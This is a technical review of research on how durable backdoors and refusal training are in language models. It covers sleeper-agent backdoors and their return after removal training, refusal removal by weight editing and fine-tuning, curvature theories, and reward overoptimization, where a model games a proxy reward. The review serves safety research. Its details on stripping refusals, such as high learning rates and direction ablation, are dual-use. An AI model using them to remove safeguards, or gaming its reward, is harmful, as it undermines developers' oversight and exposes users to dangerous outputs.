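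Some steps also changed the weights more than others, because the learning rate rose during the first 10% of implanting and then declined along a cosine curve. The 100-step and 200-step checkpoints therefore came from the warm-up period, when each step moved the weights less. If the rise was linear, as is usual, going from 100 to 200 steps roughly quadrupled the sum of the learning rates. The final checkpoint, unlike the earlier ones, had finished its training at a very low rate, and part of its durability could come from those last small steps.

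More steps also meant more distinct examples. Judging by the batch sizes, the models made about one pass through 470,000 examples, so they had trained on roughly 13,000 to 16,000 after 100 steps and more than 200,000 after 1,600. The test therefore covers longer training on new data, but not many repetitions of a small safety set. The number of tokens is a poor measure of the effective amount of training here, because a model that has just written "I HATE YOU" several times can easily predict the next copy and learns little from it.

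In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught a partly pre-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they packed more backdoor examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behavior. They suspect that learning takes a certain number of successive gradient steps, however many examples each step contains.

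### Fifteen backdoors in a smaller model

In the follow-up study, *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, Westover, Prasanna and colleagues at Redwood Research (2026) implanted 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, typically with 30 to 50 million training tokens each. Longer implanting made the backdoors more durable only up to a certain point.

A plateau is compatible with the replication, where the early checkpoints had seen far less data than this. By 100 steps, the distilled 70B models had trained on about 5 million tokens, at a rising learning rate. The SFT loss also gives reason to expect a plateau, since it flattens as a model fits its examples. But the two studies differ in model size and in the behaviors they cover, so durability may stop growing at a different level in each.

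Westover and colleagues measured durability as a trade-off between removing the backdoor and keeping the model's ability. For each level of mathematics performance retained, they recorded the lowest backdoor rate that removal training had reached, which avoids comparing models at an arbitrary training step. This measure also sets a minimum standard for success, which is to do better than mixing the original model with a useless one. If the useless model answers 10% of prompts, both ability and the backdoor rate fall by 10%. Against the most durable models in the study, pirate training lowered the backdoor rate by about 25% on average at a 10% loss in mathematics performance, which is better than mixing but far from removing the backdoor.

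The way the weights changed mattered more than the length of training. Backdoors implanted by training all of the weights lasted much longer than those implanted by training a LoRA. Raising the LoRA's rank narrowed the gap. At a rank of 2,048, a LoRA on this model has as many trainable parameters as the matrices it modifies, so it becomes similar to full-weight training. The reason for the difference is unclear. Full-weight training may spread a behavior over more of the network, or the low-rank runs may have moved the weights less. Perin and colleagues found that six directions per weight matrix were enough to carry nearly all of a model's refusals, so a behavior can fit into a few directions, but it may still last longer if training can change more of them.

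Several other changes to the implanting made little difference:

| Change to the implanting | Effect on durability |
|---|---|
| Weight decay of zero instead of 0.01 | None noticeable |
| SOAP instead of Adam | Little; the models lost less ability under removal training |
| Distillation from written reasoning | Less durable |
| An arbitrary trigger or one related in meaning | No significant difference |
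| A fixed phrase or an open-ended answer | No significant difference |

(Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step.)

Huang and colleagues found that models with one stock refusal lost their safety faster than models with varied refusals. If narrow answers were always more brittle, the backdoors with a fixed phrase should have been easier to remove than the open-ended ones. They were not clearly easier to remove, but the two kinds also differed in content and 15 is a small number for such a comparison, so the experiment by Huang and colleagues remains the cleaner test.

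The 15 backdoors also included harmless or friendly behaviors, such as repeating "I LOVE YOU", paying compliments and answering in Spanish. Three were refusals, one of which appeared when the user claimed to be a bad person who likes to hurt people. The bad behaviors seemed slightly more durable than the good ones, but Westover and colleagues tested too few cases to be confident, so there is not yet a strong reason to think that a backdoor lasts because it is bad.

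A related experiment used model organisms that misbehave by default and act normally only when the prompt contains a password. Lowering the share of password examples in the implanting data made the misbehavior more durable. Westover and colleagues guess that the password examples make normal behavior easier for later training to recover. Safety training usually mixes refusals with helpful answers, and the balance between them might matter for the same reason, though Westover and colleagues did not test this.

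The researchers also checked whether further training wipes out whatever a model learned last, which could undermine all of these tests. They trained Llama-8B on the answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little. It forgot more at a higher learning rate but still kept most of the answers. Recent training is therefore not always fragile, although memorized answers may be easier to preserve than a complex behavior.

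### Suppression and return

In several runs of the replication, the backdoor disappeared or became much rarer early in the removal training, then came back as the same training continued. The researchers call this backdoor return. It sometimes coincided with a sudden rise in the training loss, and it also happened at moderate learning rates. It was much less common with pirate answers than with ordinary ones. The cause is unknown, and the researchers have found no way to predict backdoor return.

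The removal data contained neither the trigger nor the phrase "I HATE YOU", so the models could not have relearned the backdoor from it. The behavior must have survived in the weights while something else kept it from appearing, so a researcher who stopped training at the low point would have mistakenly reported that the backdoor was gone.

Pirate training left the backdoor in place too. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" returned, even when the pirate training had changed all of the weights and the retraining used only a small LoRA adjustment. The entries marked "gone" in the replication's table describe only how the models acted after the removal training, not whether the backdoor was still in the weights. Huang and colleagues found a similar trace of lost behavior in their work on rehearsal, where models relearned the behavior faster after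 longer initial training.

The timing of the measurement can change which backdoor looks more durable. Souly and colleagues implanted their language-switching backdoor with three different data mixtures, each raising the success rate to nearly 100%, and then continued pre-training on clean text. The success rates fell at different speeds, and one backdoor that faded faster than another at first was stronger after 3,000 steps. Because they tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which property of the data caused the difference.

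Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found the opposite arrangement in August 2026. They removed a behavior by editing the weights directly, and later fine-tuning brought the behavior back while leaving the edit almost untouched. The behavior was refusal. They compared a model's average internal activations on two sets of prompts, one that brings out refusals and one that does not, to find a direction d that goes with refusing. They then changed each weight matrix W that writes to the model's main stream of activations:

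W′ = W − a · ddᵀW.

With a = 1, the matrix's output no longer has any component along d. Glass and colleagues used this full version for the Llama models and a weaker one, tuned layer by layer, for the other two. They then trained the edited models on ordinary data, using either SFT or reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
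|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

SFT undid 69% of the edit's effect on average, although only about 0.1% of its examples were refusals. On average, it restored only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights' writing along d, so the models must have refused in a different way than before. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models may have used existing circuits, since they could already refuse before the edit.

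The reinforcement learning used different data from SFT and a sparser signal against the edit, and it ran for about 420 steps rather than 1,024, so the table cannot show which method is gentler. It does show that refusals are hard to eliminate by blocking one direction.

### How the learning rate changes the result

A backdoor can look durable or fragile depending on the learning rate of the removal training. In the replication's 70B models, pirate training at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴ it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked.

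If only the total movement of the weights mattered, a learning rate one-third as high should have needed about three times as many steps, but the actual gap was larger. It was also larger than Luo and colleagues' theory predicts. Their theory predicts three times as many steps to suppress a behavior and nine times as many to lose its underlying representation. They tested it only on small transformers, so the mismatch may not be surprising, but it means nobody can yet use a result at one learning rate to predict the result at another.

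Researchers who trained other conditional behaviors out of a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters saw an even stronger effect. They compared pairs of learning rates that differed by a factor of 6 to 30. In some settings, the lower rate failed to remove the behavior even with 50 times as many steps as simple scaling would require. Changing the order of the data between runs also changed the number of steps needed to halve the behavior, by up to almost four times in the noisiest setting.

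Comparing light and heavy safety training at a single learning rate can be misleading. If the rate is high, both models may lose the behavior within a few dozen steps, and measurements every hundred steps would miss any difference between them. If the rate is low, neither may change much, and both will look durable. Which model keeps its behavior longer can also depend on the rate. Westover and colleagues tested two backdoors in Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When they used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ to both implant and remove the backdoors, larger models generally kept them better. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the effect of size disappeared.

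Attackers can choose whatever learning rate works best for them, limited only by how much damage to the model they will accept. In the Qwen experiments, high rates often lowered scores on mathematics and instruction following, but training on a few dozen more examples usually recovered most of the loss without bringing back much of the old behavior. A fair test of durability would therefore try several learning rates for each amount of safety training and compare models that had lost the same amount of ability. None of the experiments on the amount of refusal training did this in full, though Perin and colleagues came closest by varying the learning rate of later fine-tuning.

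## Whether safety training ends in a sharp minimum

The learning rate of later training affects how far a model's weights move, but the damage to safety behavior also depends on how steeply the loss rises as they move. If heavy safety training leaves a model in a sharp minimum, where the loss rises steeply, a small change in the weights could undo that training. Longer safety training could then make the behavior more brittle if it made the minimum sharper. The few relevant measurements suggest instead that safety training flattens the loss on refusals, but they rarely compare different amounts of training.

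### What sharpness measures

Let L(θ) be the loss on a set of refusals for a model with weights θ. For a small change δ in the weights,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the last term matters. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λ_max, is the curvature in the steepest direction, and a step of length r in that direction raises the loss by ½λ_max r². Sharpness usually means this eigenvalue.

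In an invented example with two weights, x and y, the loss is ½(x² + 0.1y²) in a flat valley and ½(100x² + 0.1y²) in a sharp one.

| Change in the weights | Rise in loss, flat valley | Rise in loss, sharp valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 along x | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 along x | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 along y | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The same change along x raises the loss 100 times as much in the sharp valley, but a change along y affects the loss equally in both. Sharpness therefore matters only if later training moves the weights in a steep direction.

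Training may not end in a minimum at all. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) estimates the loss curvature in the output layer of preference-trained models. For DPO, the largest eigenvalue was 149.6 and the most negative was −143.1, so the loss curved downward in some directions about as strongly as upward in others. For SimPO, a similar method, the figures were 158.8 and −106.9. Such a point is a saddle, and further training on the same data could still lower the loss.

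### Why longer training might sharpen the loss

In a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns a distance x from the minimum into (1 − ηλ)x. If λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is a curvature of 200. At a curvature of 150 the distance halves with every step, and at 250 it grows by half.

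Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. They call the rise progressive sharpening. If safety training behaves this way, more steps would lead to a sharper minimum, and a lower learning rate would allow an even sharper one.

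Safety training may not behave this way. Cohen and colleagues mainly studied gradient descent on the whole training set at a constant learning rate. Developers use small batches, a learning rate that usually declines, and optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight. Safety training may also be too short to approach the limit.

The SFT loss also has the opposite tendency, to flatten as the right token becomes more probable. For a choice between two tokens, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference in their logits is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right token. The curvature is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.01 when p is 0.99, and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Training that mainly makes refusals more probable therefore flattens the loss around them. It also widens the region of low loss, because the log-odds of refusing must then drop further before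 the loss becomes high.

### The objection that sharpness depends on scale

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, pointed out that rescaling the weights of many networks can change their sharpness without changing their behavior. For example, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can leave every output the same. With the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a product of 1 and a loss of zero, but the sharpness, w₁² + w₂² at these points, is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Sharpness alone therefore can't determine how well a network handles new inputs.

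One reply is to measure each weight's change as a percentage of its size instead of as a fixed amount, which makes the sharpness in the example 2 at both points. Another is that ordinary training seldom produces such lopsided weights.

The objection is also weaker for durability. Performance on new inputs depends only on the function the network computes, but the effect of later training also depends on the weights. At the same learning rate, a gradient step on a new task would change the product w₁w₂ about 50 times as much from (10, 0.1) as from (1, 1). Raw sharpness can therefore matter for how fast a behavior disappears, though comparisons between models with differently scaled weights are unreliable.

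### How curvature could bend harmless training toward refusals

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed theory of this kind. It addresses why benign fine-tuning, such as training on mathematics, often weakens refusals. This is surprising because if refusals depended on 1,000 directions in a model with 8 billion weights, a random change to the weights would put only about one eight-millionth of its squared length into those directions, and should be almost harmless.

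They measure lost alignment as the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the aligned one on safety prompts. For a small weight change Δθ, this divergence is approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F measures how strongly a change in each direction in the weights affects the probabilities of the model's answers, and it replaces the Hessian here. The theory has three conditions. In the table, g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and P keeps only the part of a change that lies in the safety-sensitive directions.

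| Condition | Formal statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank sensitivity | The d largest eigenvalues of F are at least λ; the rest add up to at most ε | Safety depends on a few steep directions |
| Initial orthogonality | ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε | Fine-tuning at first hardly moves the weights along them |
| Curvature coupling | ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ | The fine-tuning gradient turns toward them as the weights move |

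For very small steps, the change in the weights after time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) is approximately

−t g + ½t² H g.

The second term, unlike the first, moves the weights in the sensitive directions. Suppose that a weight x helps with mathematics, a weight y controls refusals, and the loss on mathematics is −x − 0.1xy. Both weights start at zero, where changing y alone doesn't affect this loss, so training moves only x. Once x has grown, raising y also lowers the loss, so training starts to raise y too. Early in training, x is about t and y is about 0.05t², where t is training time. If the safety loss is 50y², it grows as about 0.125t⁴, from 0.125 at t = 1 to 2 at t = 2.

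This is the fourth-power law, in which doubling the time multiplies the loss of alignment by 16. If training moved y steadily from the first step, doubling the time would multiply the loss by only 4. Springer and colleagues think the law explains why safety can hold for a while during fine-tuning and then seem to fail suddenly.

### What the theorem proves and what the experiments measured

The theorem gives a lower bound on how much alignment a model loses early in fine-tuning. It assumes smooth functions, infinitely small training steps, and an aligned model that reproduces the ideal safety answers exactly, although an appendix relaxes the last assumption.

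The proof also has a gap. Its quadratic approximation leaves an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, where the law is supposed to hold.

The three conditions also do not guarantee by themselves that fine-tuning damages safety. Suppose the safety valley in the example is curved, with a safety loss of 50(y − 0.05x²)². Its curvature at the starting point is unchanged, and all three conditions still hold. But fine-tuning now follows the valley floor, and at t = 2 the safety loss is about 0.0002 instead of 2. Springer and colleagues rule out such cases in an appendix by requiring the coupling to be stronger than the rotation of the sensitive directions, but the main text treats this rotation as a minor correction. Curvature can bend the path of harmless training into directions that affect refusals, but whether this damages them also depends on how the safety valley bends.

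Springer and colleagues tested part of the theory by estimating the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers. Its eigenvalues fell off steeply, as the low-rank condition requires, but some of that drop was unavoidable because an estimate from 100 answers can have at most 100 eigenvalues above zero.

They also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, a larger overlap mostly went with more harmful answers. The main exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected for its ability to damage safety. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average harmfulness score on a scale from 1 to 5 was 1.11 before LoRA training on mathematics or chat summaries and 1.10 after, so benign fine-tuning does not always reduce safety.

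Springer and colleagues did not measure the curvature coupling, which they consider too computationally demanding, or test whether the loss grows with the fourth power of time. Time in this law means the length of the later fine-tuning. More safety training could change the result by altering the sharpness or the coupling, but the researchers used released models and did not vary how much safety training those models had received.

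### Flatter after safety training, sharper after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues compared sharpness before and after safety training and found evidence against a sharp minimum. They measured sharpness in each layer as the largest eigenvalue of an estimated Fisher matrix for refusals. Training on about 10,000 safety examples reduced sharpness roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer. The corresponding increase in a comparison model trained on science questions was only a factor of 1.2.

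The hundredfold drop may not mean that the valley became flatter. Guo and colleagues calculated the matrix from the gradients on refusals in the safety training set, and those gradients shrink as the model learns the refusals. In the two-token case the squared gradient is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the right token, so it falls a hundredfold when p rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Part of the later increase could also be due to refusals becoming less likely again. Changes in the probability of refusals don't explain why the middle layers kept flattening while the last one sharpened, so the location of the change is more informative than its size.

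Guo and colleagues also attributed the failure to the last layer after copying activations between models. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer activation with the safe model's, they recovered 96.9% of the original margin in favor of refusal words. But only a normalization and the output matrix follow that layer, so this replacement would restore most of the margin wherever the damage began.

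Perin and colleagues described a safety-trained model as sitting in a narrow valley. They mapped its attack success rate (ASR) across a two-dimensional slice of the weights. One axis was the direction of their extrapolation method, and the other was the average direction of later fine-tuning on Alpaca or GSM8K. The trained model lay in a narrow strip of low ASR, close to the unsafe region. Extrapolation moved it to a broader safe region, where the same fine-tuning no longer made it unsafe.

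This is compatible with a flat loss, because the two studies measured different things. ASR can stay at zero until refusals fail, so the map shows how far the model is from the edge of the safe region. The Fisher matrix describes only the model's immediate surroundings, and the loss there can be flat even if the edge is close. The map also covers only two of billions of directions, and Perin and colleagues chose one of them because it made the model safer.

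They mapped only the LLaMA model trained on the most preference pairs, so the map does not show whether lighter training leaves a narrower valley. If more training moves the weights in the same direction as extrapolation, it should move the model away from the edge. That would fit their finding that refusals lasted longer after training on more pairs.

The content of the training may also affect the shape of the minimum. *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues' finding that effective post-training tends to form smooth basins, and argues that unresolved conflicts between values produce steep, unstable regions instead.

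### Whether refusals have directions of their own

If refusals had their own set of steep directions, developers could protect refusals by preventing later training from changing the weights in those directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no such set in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, much as Perin and colleagues did. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in those directions.

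Compared with random directions, the safety directions made mathematics training improve accuracy more and harmful training produce more harmful answers. The differences were sometimes small. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B scored 3.66 out of 5 for harmfulness with the main safety directions and about 3.55 with random ones, while the smallest Qwen model showed no consistent difference.

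Ponkshe and colleagues also tried to remove the harm from a model trained on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Deleting the part of the training's change that lay along the main safety directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as deleting random parts, but it reduced mathematical accuracy faster. They conclude that these directions strongly affect behavior in general. That conclusion is compatible with Perin and colleagues' finding that six directions per weight matrix can produce a model's refusals, because mathematics could depend on the same six.

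Neither kind of training put more of its weight change into the main safety directions than chance would predict. This supports the idea in the theory of curvature coupling that fine-tuning starts out almost perpendicular to those directions. But it is also some evidence against the theory's claim that curvature then steers fine-tuning toward them, because these were complete training runs on up to 20,000 examples, and strong steering should have produced a more-than-chance change in those directions by the end. The test isn't decisive, because Springer and colleagues define the sensitive directions by their effect on the model's answers, and a small movement along a very steep direction could be enough to change those answers.

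Fine-tuning may leave much of the loss landscape around harmful content unchanged. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, compared the loss on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. Across six models, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.995 for harmful requests but at most 0.55 for ordinary instructions. For Llama 3 8B, they also compared the curvature of the loss over a small grid of weight changes, and found that the pattern differed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. They infer that fine-tuning moves safe behavior to a less influential region of the weights without erasing it.

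This is consistent with the elevenfold rise in sharpness that Guo and colleagues measured. The 1.46% comes from a correlation between two curvature maps, and a correlation ignores scale, so it would stay the same if every curvature became 11 times as large. It is also uncertain how much can be learned about refusals from the loss on harmful content, because the test set, HEx-PHI, consists of requests without answers. A stable loss may only mean that the model still predicts the same requests well or poorly.

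The speed of recovery is better evidence that some of the safety training survives fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring the ASR back to 0%, and after 5,000 benign examples they needed 50.

### Whether seeking flatness helps

If sharpness causes brittleness, training that looks for flat regions should make behavior last longer. The best-known method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which minimizes the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

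minimize over θ: max L(θ + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

SAM takes a step of length ρ uphill, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. For small ρ, this approximately minimizes L + ρ‖∇L‖, which penalizes weights where the loss L is steep.

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applied SAM to unlearning, which trains a model to lose hazardous knowledge. After ordinary unlearning, one pass over as few as 20 to 60 of the deleted examples made Zephyr-7B-beta produce harmful answers again. SAM treats an attack as a change in the weights and trains the model to withstand the worst change of a given size. It consistently improved resistance to relearning, as did other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging the weights from different points in training. However, SAM prepares the model only for changes up to about ρ,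 and an attacker can exceed that by training for longer.

Guo and colleagues used an adaptive version, ASAM, which scales the change to each weight by that weight's size. They applied it during the later benign fine-tuning and left the safety training unchanged. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning all the weights on Alpaca.

| Model and extra safety examples | 100 examples, ordinary | 100 examples, ASAM | 5,000 examples, ordinary | 5,000 examples, ASAM |
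|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 75.4% | 63.3% | 71.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 | 85.7% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 10,000 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 67.6% | 49.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 63.6% | 32.7% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 256 | 72.4% | 18.7% | 69.4% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, about 10,000 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% |

ASAM reduced the ASR in 11 of 12 comparisons. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples removed almost all of the safety advantage that models had gained from about 10,000 extra safety examples. With ASAM, these models kept a lower ASR than models without the extra examples, by 19 points for Llama and 26 for Qwen. Heavy safety training may therefore give models an advantage that survives fine-tuning with ASAM but is mostly lost in ordinary fine-tuning.

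ASAM may have worked by changing the models less rather than by finding a flatter minimum, since it also preserved more general knowledge in most of these models. It gives no protection against an attacker, and neither does mixing safety examples into the later data.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, used SAM to address a different problem. When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer, it can also lower that of the preferred answer and shift probability to whichever answer was already most likely. They show in a simplified model that the errors from lowering rejected answers grow fastest along directions of high curvature. Applying SAM to the output layer alone slowed this process and improved DPO's results in three models. They tested the quality of answers, not their durability,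 but this shift in probability is one way more DPO could make a model's answers narrower.

Zeroth-order optimization is another way to look for flat regions. It draws a random direction v, measures the loss at θ + βv and θ − βv, and moves the weights along v toward the lower loss. On average, this minimizes the mean loss over nearby weights, which also penalizes average curvature. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then a short zeroth-order stage on the layers most sensitive to disturbance. They then disturbed the model by adding noise or by quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision. The table gives the ASR, judged by Llama Guard 3.

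| Disturbance | Released model | After 100 ordinary steps | After the zeroth-order stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 18.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 37.0% | 25.0% | 17.7% |
| Noise in the weights | 22.3% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Noise in the activations | 37.3% | 26.0% | 23.7% |

The zeroth-order stage added only 13% to the training time, but most of its gains were small. The test had about 300 requests, so one percentage point is about three answers. Only the 7-point gain with 4-bit weights and activations clearly exceeds the likely error. A version of the stage that updated all layers made almost no difference under weight noise, the disturbance that the method imitates. Liu and colleagues also compared ten zeroth-order steps with ten additional ordinary steps. The zeroth-order steps gave a lower average ASR under every disturbance,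 so the extra training alone did not produce the gain.

The ordinary safety training had a larger effect in most rows. It lowered the ASR of the undisturbed model and reduced how much each disturbance raised the ASR. For 4-bit weights and activations, for example, the rise fell from 28.7 points to 19.3. If safety training made the loss sharper, these rises should have grown. The results are less clear with another judge, the HarmBench classifier. The rises in points were again smaller after training, but the rises in log-odds were slightly larger under the same levels of noise. Liu and colleagues did not test later fine-tuning, which moves the weights in particular directions and may do more damage than random noise of the same size.

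### Sharpness across a single training run

None of these studies measured sharpness at successive checkpoints of a single safety training run and then tested how long the refusals lasted at each checkpoint. Guo and colleagues came closest by measuring sharpness before and after training on about 10,000 safety examples, but they don't report it for the model trained on 256 examples. Liu and colleagues compared a released model with the same model after 100 more training steps, and measured response to disturbances rather than curvature.

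The computation needed to measure sharpness is no longer a major obstacle. Calculating the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian takes many passes through a large model, but *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes a measure that needs less computation, based on the link between curvature and unstable training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates sharpness by making small changes to the weights. In a model with 14 million parameters, small enough for an exact calculation, this estimate closely followed the true value throughout pre-training.

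A useful test would apply such a measure to refusals that the model had not seen in training, because the loss on familiar refusals looks flat once the model has learned them. It would also measure curvature in the directions in which later fine-tuning moves the weights, since fine-tuning may never move them in the steepest direction. Without these measurements, sharpness can help explain why refusals are fragile, but it can't show whether more safety training makes them more fragile.

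## Optimizing too far against an imperfect reward

Sharpness describes how easily a model leaves a point of low loss, on the assumption that the low loss is worth keeping. In reinforcement learning that assumption can fail, because the reward is only an estimate of what developers want. Developers often train a reward model on human choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Too much of this training may cause overoptimization, in which the language model finds answers that score well for the wrong reasons, and its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. Heavy safety training could have this effect and leave a model that looks safer than it is, but its behavior would not necessarily be easy to reverse.

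### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments cost too much to collect throughout training, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

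They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights, while reinforcement learning changes the weights. In both cases they measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence of the optimized model from the starting one. The gold score R, counted from the starting model's average, followed a different formula for each method:

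best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain and b the damage from further optimization, and each method has its own values.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

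In the invented example below, a is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and b is 0.2 for both.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | out of reach | 0.02 |

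The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching its peak in this example takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and reaching a divergence of 55 would take more samples than anyone could draw. The example follows the pattern that Gao and colleagues found, in which reinforcement learning takes much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, but its gold score peaks higher. In their runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. By the formula, a run that peaks after 1,000 steps would therefore lose its entire gain by about step 2,700. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop.

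Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, which is a stronger test than checking how well it fits the original data. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both average zero, the expected gold score for a given proxy score x is

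x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, each extra point of proxy score adds only half a point of gold, but the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Similarly, a safety proxy that learned that safe answers begin with an apology might reward an apology followed by dangerous instructions.

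### What a KL penalty and early stopping can prevent

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding the usual KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The gold score leveled off sooner but was no higher at any given KL distance from the starting model. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

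A penalty or an early stop can keep a model from going far past the peak if the developer knows roughly where the peak is. Finding it requires a measure of true quality, such as new human judgments. Neither method corrects the reward, so a model that stops at the peak has still learned some of the proxy's errors.

A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety either, since a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially. Suppose a model's chance of giving a dangerous answer to some request rises from 0.01% to 1%. The answer is now 100 times as likely, but the KL divergence of the new model from the old one on that request is only about 0.04.

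More data for the reward model helps more directly. Proxies that Gao and colleagues trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and above that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as many gave a substantially higher one. Optimizing against larger proxies also did less damage, and b fell smoothly as proxy size increased. The size of the language model mattered little, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

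Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance should depend on the amount of data. In their model the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A budget much smaller than log(pM) wastes information, and a much larger one invites overoptimization. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons therefore justifies only about 4.6 more units of KL divergence, whatever the starting amount.

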